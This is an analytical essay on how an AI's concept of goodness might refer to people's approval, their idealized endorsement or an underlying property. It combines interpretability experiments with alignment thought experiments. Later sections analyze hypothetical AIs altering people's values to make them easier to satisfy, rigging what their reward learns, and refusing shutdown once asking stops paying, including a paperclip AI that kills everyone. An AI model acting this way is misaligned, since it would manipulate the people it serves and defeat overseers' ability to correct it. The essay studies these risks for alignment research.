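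A model that simply reproduced the distribution of people's approval would have divided its answers as people did. A model that tracked goodness might well keep to one answer, but so might a model that prefers whichever verdict is more common or more lenient. Cases where people nearly all agree are the least informative, because actual approval, idealized endorsement and goodness are most likely to coincide there.

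*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) comes closest to changing approval alone. The experiment took 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum and added a sentence about what other people thought, for example that most people the narrator had talked to said the narrator had overreacted. The events stayed the same, but reports of blame made the four models tested more likely to blame the narrator. This result could reflect tracking either approval or goodness. The people the narrator talked to may know something that the story leaves out, so a model that tracked goodness would have reason to treat their opinion as evidence about what happened.

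Verdicts also depend on things that should make no difference. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the dilemmas from another point of view, 24.3% of the verdicts changed. Agreement between different structured prompts, such as those asking for the verdict before or after the explanation, was only 67.6%.

The language in which a model reasons has a similar influence. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), Li, Kang and De Bie gave nine models dilemmas in English or Chinese and separately told them which of the two to reason in. Changing the language of the dilemma moved the verdicts by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and changing the language of the reasoning moved them by 7.2. Reasoning in Chinese may bring out what Chinese writers tend to approve of, in which case the model tracks what more than one community approves of. Or the model may apply a single standard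 unreliably. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it measured only what the models wrote.

### What is true and what people believe

Researchers have made more progress with a similar distinction, between what is true and what someone believes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. They found one part of the hidden state that holds the color and another, at the end of the question, that selects whether the answer follows Anna's belief or reality. They then copied the selecting part from a text about a different object in a different color. In every test case, the answer switched from the cup's real color to the color Anna believed, and the other object's color never appeared. When they removed the selecting part from one model,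 its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero.

The experiment also shows why a probe is not enough, since the information it decodes may play no role in the computation a researcher is studying. From the hidden state at the color word, a probe could classify with perfect accuracy whether the color belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But the part of that hidden state that controlled the color did not distinguish between the two, and changing it altered both answers in the same way.

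In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and compared two sorts of false statement. Some were widely believed in the figure's time, such as that a luminiferous ether carries light, and the others would have seemed false even then. Truth was therefore constant while endorsement varied. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction that separated the two sorts was almost orthogonal to the direction that separated true statements from false ones (cosine −0.003).

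Training the model to answer in character barely changed how it represented truth. On a scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones, the period's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. Training that instead made the model broadly misaligned raised some falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, so the measure can detect such changes.

Probes can also do better than a model's own answers where many people are mistaken. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports scores of 0.80 to 0.94 for probes that detect correct answers, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for methods that use the model's output. The gap mostly disappeared on ordinary questions. However, *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that when researchers implanted false facts in a model through prompts or further training, standard truth probes classified them as true.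 Only probes trained specifically to detect implanted facts could distinguish most of them from real ones.

These methods carry over to goodness only in part. Researchers can train a truth probe because they know which statements are true without asking how many people believe them. They have no comparable labels for goodness. They could use practices that people once approved of and now condemn, such as slavery, but a probe trained on these might learn the difference between past and present approval.

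Cases in which people are misinformed can show that a network does not track actual approval, but they can't show whether it tracks idealized endorsement or the property behind it. Idealization removes the misinformation that separates belief from truth in these cases. A fully informed Darwin, for example, would not believe in the ether. Telling idealized endorsement from the property behind it requires cases in which people who know everything relevant would still approve of different things.

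### A test with matched cases

Suppose a town is deciding whether to drink from a sacred spring. In one version of the story, the water keeps the town's children healthy, and in another it makes them ill. Either version can also specify whether the townspeople would approve of drinking the water if they knew its effects and reasoned without error. They might approve even if it makes the children ill, because they care most about honoring the spring.

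The story has to treat interests narrowly, as things like health and safety, because on the widest version of Railton's reduction basis, any change in people's informed endorsement also changes their interests.

Let s(e, n) be the score that the network's concept of goodness gives to the plan, where e is 1 if informed people would approve and 0 if not, and n is 1 if the children stay healthy and 0 if not. The average effects of endorsement and of needs are

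D_E = ½[s(1,0) − s(0,0) + s(1,1) − s(0,1)]

D_N = ½[s(0,1) − s(0,0) + s(1,1) − s(1,0)].

If the concept tracks the townspeople's informed endorsement, D_E should be positive and D_N zero. If it tracks whether needs are met, the reverse should hold.

The townspeople's endorsement matters only on the flexible reading, where the people in an outcome judge that outcome. On the rigidified reading, real people judge it, so researchers would repeat the experiment with evidence about real people, such as a report that volunteers from many countries studied the town's plan for a year and approved of it once they knew everything relevant.

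A network might also track what ordinary readers or raters would say about the story. Readers would object to a plan that makes children ill, so this network would respond to the change in needs just as a network that tracked needs would. To separate the two, some stories should contain a harm that the network can work out but most readers would miss, such as a dangerous interaction between the minerals in the water and a common medicine. The hypotheses then predict different patterns:

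| What changes in the story | Ordinary readers' approval | Flexible reading | Rigidified reading | Property reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What informed townspeople would approve of | Little change | Score changes | No change | No change |
| What informed real people would approve of | Little change | No change | Score changes | No change |
| The children's health, with both groups' informed approval fixed | Score changes | No change | No change | Score changes |
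| A harm that readers miss but informed people would object to | No change | Score changes | Score changes | Score changes |

Researchers should check the predictions about readers' approval by asking people to rate the same stories. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, did this for morality and grammar, using 68 sentences that varied independently in the two. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the model Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. The model rated a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10. Interfering with the model's moral direction made its grammar ratings more accurate.

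A small effect of endorsement in the spring story could be spillover of this kind. As a control, researchers could vary something pleasant but irrelevant, such as how well written the story is, and see whether the score changes as much. Cho and colleagues did not find the confusion about grammar in the closed models they tested, so the control may matter less for those.

### Why the model's answer would not settle it

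A model could repeat what people often write, that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, while choosing its own actions by predicted approval. So the simplest form of the test, asking the model whether the plan is good, might not show how it chooses its actions.

A model's answers can also change without the representation behind them changing. When Li and colleagues trained four models to prefer the crowd's verdicts, the models' accuracy in giving those verdicts rose to between 69% and 78%, but the similarities among their hidden states matched the similarities among human judgments no better than before. Training the hidden states directly improved this match several times over but changed the answers only a little.

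The score s should therefore come from whatever part of the network guides its choices. Researchers could measure it as follows:

1. Have the model choose between plans in ordinary cases, and find the parts of the hidden state that change the choice when copied from one case to another.
2. Find separate parts that control its answers to "Would these people approve if they knew everything?" and "Will the children be healthy?"
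3. Record the activity of the choice-guiding parts in the spring stories, using several wordings. Liga and colleagues found that many supposedly moral features mostly responded to the word "morally", and a feature could respond to "approve" in the same way.
4. Copy only the part for informed approval from one version of a story to another and see whether the choice changes, then do the same with the part for health.

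The last step would show whether the choice depends on predicted endorsement, predicted health or both. It would also help with the problem that informed approval is evidence about health. If a report that volunteers approved made the model expect healthier children, the part representing predicted health would change too, but researchers could restore its earlier value before measuring the choice.

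The model also has to represent the stories as true. Models can answer as if a claim were true without representing it that way, as the experiments with historical figures showed, and they may do so here because it is implausible that informed volunteers would approve of making children ill. Researchers could check with a truth probe or implant the claim through training, but an implanted claim may still be represented differently from a real belief.

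The model must also be able to predict endorsement. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, including Railton, 2026) tested whether models could judge if an act would be acceptable to a character with certain values. In one case, the character valued both ethical conduct in public service and forgiveness, and the question was whether to punish a fire chief who had taken wood for himself by mistake. The correct answer was "ambiguous", but the model answered yes. Three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters scored between 59 and 61 out of 100 across six languages, and training on similar cases raised this to between 63 and 65. A model this weak might ignore endorsement in the spring stories only because it can't work out what people would endorse, so larger models would make the test more informative.

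Even a clear result would not distinguish a network that tracks approval itself from one that represents the property only by description, as whatever underlies real people's informed approval. Both would change their scores when told that the volunteers approved. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give the network independent evidence about what the underlying property is, and then test whether information about approval still changed its choices.

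## When the difference changes what an AI does

An AI that chooses plans by its concept of goodness may evaluate each outcome in one of three ways. It may use the judgment of the people in that outcome (the flexible reading), the judgment of actual people (the rigidified reading), or F, the property behind actual people's informed approval (the property reading). For many decisions, all three favor the same plan.

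### When nobody changes

A city can afford a clinic or a stadium but not both, and neither would change what its residents would want if they were fully informed. Their idealized selves score the clinic at 70 and the stadium at 40. The flexible and rigidified readings give the same scores because the residents' dispositions are the same under both. The property reading also gives these scores, as long as informed approval matches F. An AI that knew all this would build the clinic under all three readings.

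Decisions like this may be rarer than they seem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that designers should not treat people's preferences as fixed. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

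But what Alice wants can change without changing what she would want if fully informed. If she is just tired of salad, her idealized self may give the same advice on both days. The three readings diverge only when she changes in a way that full information and good reasoning would not reverse.

### When the AI can change people

Suppose an AI can choose between two plans. "Serve" gives people what their idealized selves already endorse. "Change" alters people's dispositions so that even their idealized selves endorse something easier to provide. If F matches actual people's informed approval, the scores might be:

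| Plan | Flexible reading | Rigidified reading | Property reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Change | 100 | 5 | 5 |

Only the flexible reading favors "Change". The altered people give their own world 100, while actual people, fully informed, would give it 5.

The 100 depends on the alteration surviving idealization. If the AI had changed people's minds by lying to them, their fully informed selves would see through the lies and score the outcome at about 5, as actual people do. Let p be the probability that the alteration survives. The expected score of "Change" on the flexible reading is then

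100p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 95p,

which is more than 70 if p is above about 0.68. So an AI with this objective has little use for propaganda that facts would refute. It does better with deep changes to people's temperament or upbringing, which are also the hardest to undo.

### "Do what I want"

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, describes a cruder version of this problem, in which people's present desires count and nobody idealizes them. He wrote the post after the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether his view was that "I should do X" means "I would try to do X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky thought this was wrong, and tried to explain why by imagining a programmer who builds an AI to follow the principle "Do what I want". The AI ends up with these scores:

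| | Programmer weakly wants X | Programmer strongly wants Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units of X exist | 20 | 0 |
| 30 units of Y exist | 0 | 60 |

If the programmer starts out weakly wanting something that is hard to obtain, the AI can do better by making him strongly want something else, such as iron atoms, and then producing a great deal of it.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the programmer can fix this design. The programmer could tell the AI to ignore how strongly he wants things, but it would still gain by making him want something it could provide with near certainty. If he forbade it to modify him at all, it could not talk to him, because talking to people changes them. If he ruled out particular ways of modifying him, the AI would have a motive to find others.

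He compares the AI's objective with an odd calculator. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator works out 2 + 3. The odd one works out what it will display after those key presses, so whatever it displays is correct. In the same way, whatever the AI makes the programmer want becomes the right thing to provide.

According to Yudkowsky, people are like the ordinary calculator, because the question they ask about what is right stays fixed. If they judged a future only by whether the people in it got what they wanted, they would be glad for someone to make them want something easy to provide.

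He then supposes that the ordinary calculator wants to build an AI to answer its question, but cannot print out the question, which is extremely complicated and exists only in the arrangement of the calculator's transistors. The calculator wants the AI to read the question there and answer it. But it cannot simply reward the AI for answering whatever the calculator asks, because the AI could earn the reward by changing the calculator to ask something easier.

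One commenter objected that people do change their desires to make them easier to satisfy, for example by studying ascetic philosophies. He asked whether anyone would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another replied that such people change only what they want as a means to something else, and keep their deeper values. The rigidified reading allows this pill and the one for licorice, but our idealized selves would not approve of wanting iron atoms.

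### Extrapolating once or repeatedly

In another comment on the post, Tom McCabe imagined that the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" had reprogrammed everyone, including the victims, to like murder. An AI could undo the reprogramming, stop people from killing each other, leaving them miserable, or create more people so that there could be more murders.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an AI that acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. McCabe asked whether such an AI should calculate humanity's volition once, when it starts running, or keep recalculating it as people change.

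Calculating it once amounts to the rigidified reading, with "actual people" meaning those who exist when the AI starts. Another commenter recommended this as an easy fix, defining human values by things that happened before the AI began to run so that it cannot satisfy them by changing people. The AI then still counts murder as bad if the reprogramming happens after it starts, but counts murder as good if the reprogramming happened earlier and no argument could reverse it. An AI that keeps recalculating counts murder as good in both cases.

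A third commenter said he would not take seriously the moral arguments of people who loved murder. McCabe replied that someone born in 1800 might have refused to listen to arguments against slavery on the same grounds. His warning applies to our present opinions, but less to a volition calculated once, because a correct calculation in 1800 would have been based on what people would think after hearing the arguments against slavery.

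If the first calculation was right, repeating it makes no difference when people only learn facts or hear better arguments. It matters when something other than a reason changes them, such as a drug, or when people with different temperaments are born. It also matters if the first calculation was wrong, and that possibility is the best argument for repeating it.

Ord tested the idea with the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that what she should do may be whatever gives everyone the most pleasure, because he counts her response to arguments as part of her moral question.

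Ord also asked about a series of changes in which a person's values approve of one change, and the new values approve of a further change that the original values would have rejected. Yudkowsky called this progress, and said the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilization. His answer is plausible for changes that people make by reasoning among themselves, but an AI that chose the steps might lead people, one approved change at a time, to values they would have refused at the start. The result, like Railton's A+, may depend on the order in which a person learns things. Yudkowsky recognized that an AI could search through a vast number of orders, and his main idea was to try them all and see where the results agree.

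Trott (2024), in *Alignment*, similarly proposes telling an AI built on a language model, in plain English, to do what a chosen person, as he was before the AI became superhuman, would have wanted after careful thought. One reader replied that this was coherent extrapolated volition for a single person. Another collected objections to the whole idea, including that a person's mood on hearing an argument may affect whether it convinces him, and that there is no standard way to make a human being more intelligent. A third agreed that there was probably no single best answer, but said he would be happy with one picked at random from the many worlds that people would love. This is a good reply if the different ways of reflecting all lead to worlds people would love, but it doesn't help if some lead people to approve of what others lead them to regard as terrible.

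A fixed standard also leaves an AI with some reasons to change people. Carroll and colleagues show this with a model in which a person's state of mind determines how he scores the AI's actions. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw them he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The AI loses 100 points for the first one by Bob's original preferences, and gains 100 for each later one by his new preferences. If Bob's preferences at each step determine the score for that step, turning him into a conspiracy theorist gives the AI a net gain from the third step on.

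If Bob's initial preferences determine every score, the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, the AI keeps him that way and would try to change him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

In another case, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI that goes by his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then dislikes being a poet, and by his new preferences each further step scores −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him. Full information might not have changed his initial preferences, because he already accepted that he might be unhappy. The rigidified reading therefore allows an AI to change people, and even to make them dislike the result, if idealized versions of their original selves approve.

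Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI that can influence people, including one based on a single privileged standard, for which they cite coherent extrapolated volition. Each objective either permits undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious one allows a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, the only plan it allows is doing nothing.

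### When the AI is unsure what people would endorse

An AI that goes by actual people's idealized judgment still has to find out what that judgment is. Suppose it has a large budget and thinks it is in one of two worlds. In world 1, people would care most about living longer if they were fully informed, and in world 2 they would care most about music. Plan L spends the money on longer lives, plan M spends it on music, and plan H divides it. The AI gives world 1 a probability of 0.4. On the rigidified reading, the scores are:

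| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 0 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| M | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| H | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The AI picks H, although H is not the best plan in either world. If it could learn which world it was in, it would choose the better of L and M and score 10. It would therefore give up as many as 3 points to find out.

Suppose another AI's concept refers directly to the property behind endorsement in world 1, which is living longer. It scores L at 10 and M at 0 whichever world it is in, so it picks L and gives up nothing to learn what people would endorse. By actual people's informed judgment, this choice has an expected score of only 4. But ignoring people's judgment may be an advantage if a drug has shaped it, as in the pill case.

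An AI that is willing to give something up to get an answer may also be able to influence that answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent recommends. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child cannot change, and the process is uninfluenceable.

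On the flexible reading, an AI can rig what counts as good by influencing what people's idealized selves will approve of. The rigidified reading prevents this by making what counts as good a fact about people who already exist. But designers can lose this protection in practice if they define informed approval as whatever a panel of informed volunteers reports, because the AI can then rig the result by choosing the volunteers.

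Checking that an AI cannot change the odds of each answer is not enough. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess as white if a coin lands heads and as black if it lands tails, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping sides. If it does, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is still one half, but it is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

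An AI can also aim at a property and still be unsure where the property applies. Suppose that its concept of goodness stands for meeting people's needs, and that it is 80% confident that a certain plan would do this. It then learns for certain that actual people would reject the plan if they were fully informed. It thinks such verdicts are 90% reliable, meaning that informed people reject nine in ten bad plans and one in ten good ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the plan is good is now

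(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

For an AI on the rigidified reading, the probability that the plan is good is 0, because being good consists in having the endorsement that the plan lacks. If a good plan would gain 10 points and a bad one would lose 2, the AI that aims at the property expects to gain about 1.7 points and goes ahead over informed people's objections, while the AI on the rigidified reading abandons the plan.

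No real AI will learn for certain what fully informed people would say. An AI on the rigidified reading will also keep some confidence in the plan if it has only a report that may be mistaken. The two AIs are therefore harder to tell apart when the evidence about informed approval is poor.

### What H wants

Alignment researchers have argued about a similar difference between aiming at a description and aiming at the thing that fits it. Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator H if it is trying to do what H wants it to do. In his example, an AI goes to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges.

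This AI is trying to do what H wants if we read "what H wants" *de dicto*, as a description the AI is trying to satisfy. It isn't trying to do what H wants if we read the phrase *de re*, as standing for the particular thing H wants, because H wants oranges and the AI is trying to buy apples. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so he counts the AI as aligned. The AI is mistaken about H's tastes and will buy oranges once someone corrects it, whereas an AI whose goal was simply to buy apples would not switch to oranges.

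The *de dicto* reading leaves open whether "what H wants" means what he wants now or what he will want later. An AI that judged its success by his later wants could buy apples and persuade him to like them. So designers who adopt this reading still have to choose between a flexible and a rigidified version.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, objected that H may be wrong about his own values and want something harmful. An AI that helped him get it would count as aligned on Christiano's definition. Christiano answered that by "wants" he meant some idealization that is hard to define, so adding "truly" would not change the meaning. Wei Dai thought readers would often misunderstand this, because "wants" ordinarily refers to what a person currently thinks he wants.

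He also worried that the definition makes some urgent problems look like mere matters of competence. An AI that is trying to help might still corrupt people's values, for example by offering them irresistible pleasures or very persuasive but wrong moral arguments. One answer is that people have preferences about how their values should change, and an AI could follow those. Wei Dai compared this with mathematics. Mathematicians want true beliefs, and their preferences about how their beliefs should change are only their best guesses about how to reach the truth. If there are truths about value too, an AI could follow people's preferences about how their values should change and still lead them away from what is good.

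This last objection applies to idealized endorsement only if people can have full information, reason without error and still be wrong about value. Someone who thinks this is possible has a reason to want the AI to aim at the property itself.

### When asking stops being worthwhile

An AI that wants to learn what people would endorse has a reason to listen to them. Some researchers hoped that such an AI would therefore be "corrigible", meaning that it would let people correct it or switch it off. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains this hope and what may be wrong with it.

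In the budget example, suppose people know which world they are in. If the AI lets them switch it off, they will carry out the right plan themselves, but less skillfully, for a score of 8. If the AI acts now instead, the best it can expect is 7, from plan H. It should therefore let them switch it off, even if it believes they are worse at carrying out plans, because they know what to aim for and it does not.

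But the AI may instead be able to refuse to let people switch it off, study them until it knows which world it is in, and then carry out L or M for a score of 10. If studying them lowers its score by less than 2 points, this is better than the 8 it expects from letting them take over. It can work this out in advance, so it has a reason to resist while it is still unsure.

The AI defers in this way only as long as people know something useful that it cannot easily learn. Suppose it has learned enough to give world 1 a probability of 0.9. Plan L now has an expected score of 9, and learning the answer for certain would add only 1. If the drawbacks of asking further outweigh that gain, the AI will stop asking and carry out L, even though it still gives a probability of 0.1 that people would endorse none of what it is doing.

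If some uncertainty remains however much evidence the AI collects, the AI averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as if it had a fixed goal. Arbital points out a problem with trying to keep the AI deferential by making it believe that it cannot learn what people value by watching them. The AI defers because it thinks people act on the right values, and if it believes that, it can learn those values from how they act.

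This can be dangerous if the AI ends up with the wrong values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. Its designers try to shut it down. They argue that if it lets them, they will at least use the right color. The AI asks what the color is, and they tell it "red". It now has nothing more to learn from them, so it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

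Designers have more room to make this kind of mistake with idealized endorsement than with the word "color", because they have to specify how to idealize people and may do it badly. The AI could then learn exactly what the badly idealized people would endorse. If real people objected, it would treat their objections only as evidence of what the idealized people would endorse.

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and supports building AIs that are uncertain about human preferences, disputed this argument. He said such an AI would act cautiously and ask permission while it was unsure, and could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given the true one zero probability. He added that if the AI's goal differed from people's by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than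 they would achieve by themselves.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops asking well before it is certain, once it expects to lose more by gathering further information than it would gain. He expects that for any rule anyone now knows how to write, the average of the possibilities left then will be far from human values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* suggests that the two men disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people's values that nothing could correct.

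In the budget example, Russell is right if world 1 and world 2 are the only possibilities. Asking then brings the AI closer to the truth, and stopping early carries a small risk. But suppose informed people would care most about something else that none of the three plans would provide. An AI that had considered only longer lives and music would never ask about it. Designers can reduce this risk by having the AI consider many more possibilities, but they cannot be sure the right one is among them.

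An AI that aims directly at F has the same reason to stop asking people once it knows enough. It may consult them about whether a plan would meet their needs, because they often know more about this than it does, but it never asks them which property to aim at. If its designers gave it the wrong one, nothing people said about their values would change its goal.

### When the AI serves different people

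Designers often train an AI on writing from one population and use it to serve another. Suppose a hospital's AI has to decide whom to tell first about a fatal illness, the patient or the family. Fully informed people in the population it learned from and in the one it serves would score the options differently:

| Option | People it learned from | People it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient first | 75 | 40 |
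| Tell the family first | 30 | 80 |

The flexible reading favors telling the family first, because the people the AI serves are the ones who live with the outcome. The rigidified reading's answer depends on who counts as "actual people". If they are the people the AI learned from, the AI should tell the patient first. If everyone in both populations counts equally, and the population the AI learned from is nine times as large, telling the patient first scores 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 40 = 71.5, and telling the family first scores 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 80 = 35. The larger group's preference then decides what the AI does in the smaller group's hospital.

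The people who give the low score of 30 are fully informed, so they know how much it matters to the patients there that their families hear first, and they still disapprove. If F is the property behind their approval, the property reading matches their judgment. A network that had learned F as the property behind the other population's approval, like the twin-trained network described earlier, would tell the family first.

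Many people will think the flexible reading gives the best answer here, though it gave the worst one when the AI could choose "Change". The difference is that nobody altered these patients and families to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues describe an objective that accounts for this difference. It scores each outcome by the preferences people would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing. At the hospital, this objective leaves the decision to the people the AI serves. It also rules out "Change" if people would have kept their dispositions without the AI.

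This objective still has drawbacks. It cannot count improvements in people's values that require the AI's help. If other people were going to put the murder pill in the water supply anyway, the objective would count the resulting approval of murder. It can also still lead an AI to change people in ways they later dislike, as in the example of the would-be poet.

An AI can face this problem without leaving the place where its designers trained it. One objection in the discussion of Trott's proposal is that different life experiences give people different values. If that is right, an AI that runs for a century will eventually serve people whose values differ from those of the people it learned from, even if it never tries to influence anyone.

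### When the AI's picture of the world changes

An AI may also discover that its concept fits the world less neatly than it seemed to. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, expects the first very capable AIs to be messy collections of parts with no clear single goal, and to sort this out as they reflect. In a discussion of this view, someone imagined an AI that tries to make lots of watery-looking stuff and later learns that the hydrogen in it can be ordinary hydrogen (protium) or a heavier form (deuterium).

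Different parts of the AI might favor different kinds of water and keep undoing each other's work. The AI might instead conclude that it wants only heavy water, or put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into ordinary water. If it settles on heavy water, we could say that it changed its goal or that it found out what its goal had been all along. The person who gave the example thought this difference might be arbitrary, since the AI would behave the same either way.

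Putnam's account of "water" doesn't settle what the AI should make. Heavy water counts as the same liquid as the AI's original samples if we classify liquids by their chemical elements, and as a different one if we also distinguish between forms of hydrogen.

The same thing could happen to F. Suppose an AI's concept of goodness stands for meeting people's needs, and among the people it learned from, those whose needs were met both felt well and were healthy. A new drug then lets people feel well while their health declines. Using the drug scores 90 for feeling and 20 for health, while banning it scores 50 and 70.

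An AI on the property reading would allow the drug if it identified needs with feeling, and ban it if it identified them with health. If it weighted both equally, it would ban the drug, because banning it would score 60 and using it 55. An AI on the rigidified reading can instead ask how actual people would weigh feeling and health if they knew about the drug. If they gave 80% of the weight to feeling, using the drug would score 76 and banning it 54. So when a concept could refer to either of two properties, idealized endorsement can give an AI a way to decide, which the property reading alone does not.

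Sometimes a concept turns out to refer to nothing. *The pointer resolution problem* gives the example of an 18th-century altruist who wonders whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. We could explain that he really cares about something else, such as whether animals can suffer, but he might walk away before we finished. Or we could just say yes or no, based on the answer to the question we think he was getting at.

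An AI whose only goal was to protect beings with souls would have no reason to prefer any outcome if there were no souls. An AI that follows the altruist's idealized endorsement could still prefer some outcomes to others, because a fully informed altruist would know there are no souls and would presumably care about suffering instead.

The example also suggests a limit to what designers can do after training. A network learns concepts only as precisely as its training requires, so a concept that designers later choose as its target may be vague or confused. *The pointer resolution problem* proposes making the intended target part of the training signal throughout, so that the network learns a more precise concept of it. To do this, the designers would need a good specification of the target themselves.

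One reader thought that modern science makes mistakes like the one about souls less likely, and that a language model would correctly interpret people's confused words anyway. Others replied that theories can predict well without having the right categories, and that moral status may be as confused an idea as the soul. Understanding what the altruist meant isn't enough for an AI to decide what to protect once it finds that nothing fits that meaning, though the first reader has a point that language models have learned a great deal about how people use words like "soul".

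Idealized endorsement might turn out to be confused in the same way. It depends on our being able to separate what a person values from what he believes, and then correct the beliefs while keeping the values. According to some objections to Trott's proposal, people's beliefs and values are not distinct in this way. If that is right, there may be no fact about what a fully informed person would want, and an AI that aimed at idealized endorsement would need some other way to choose.
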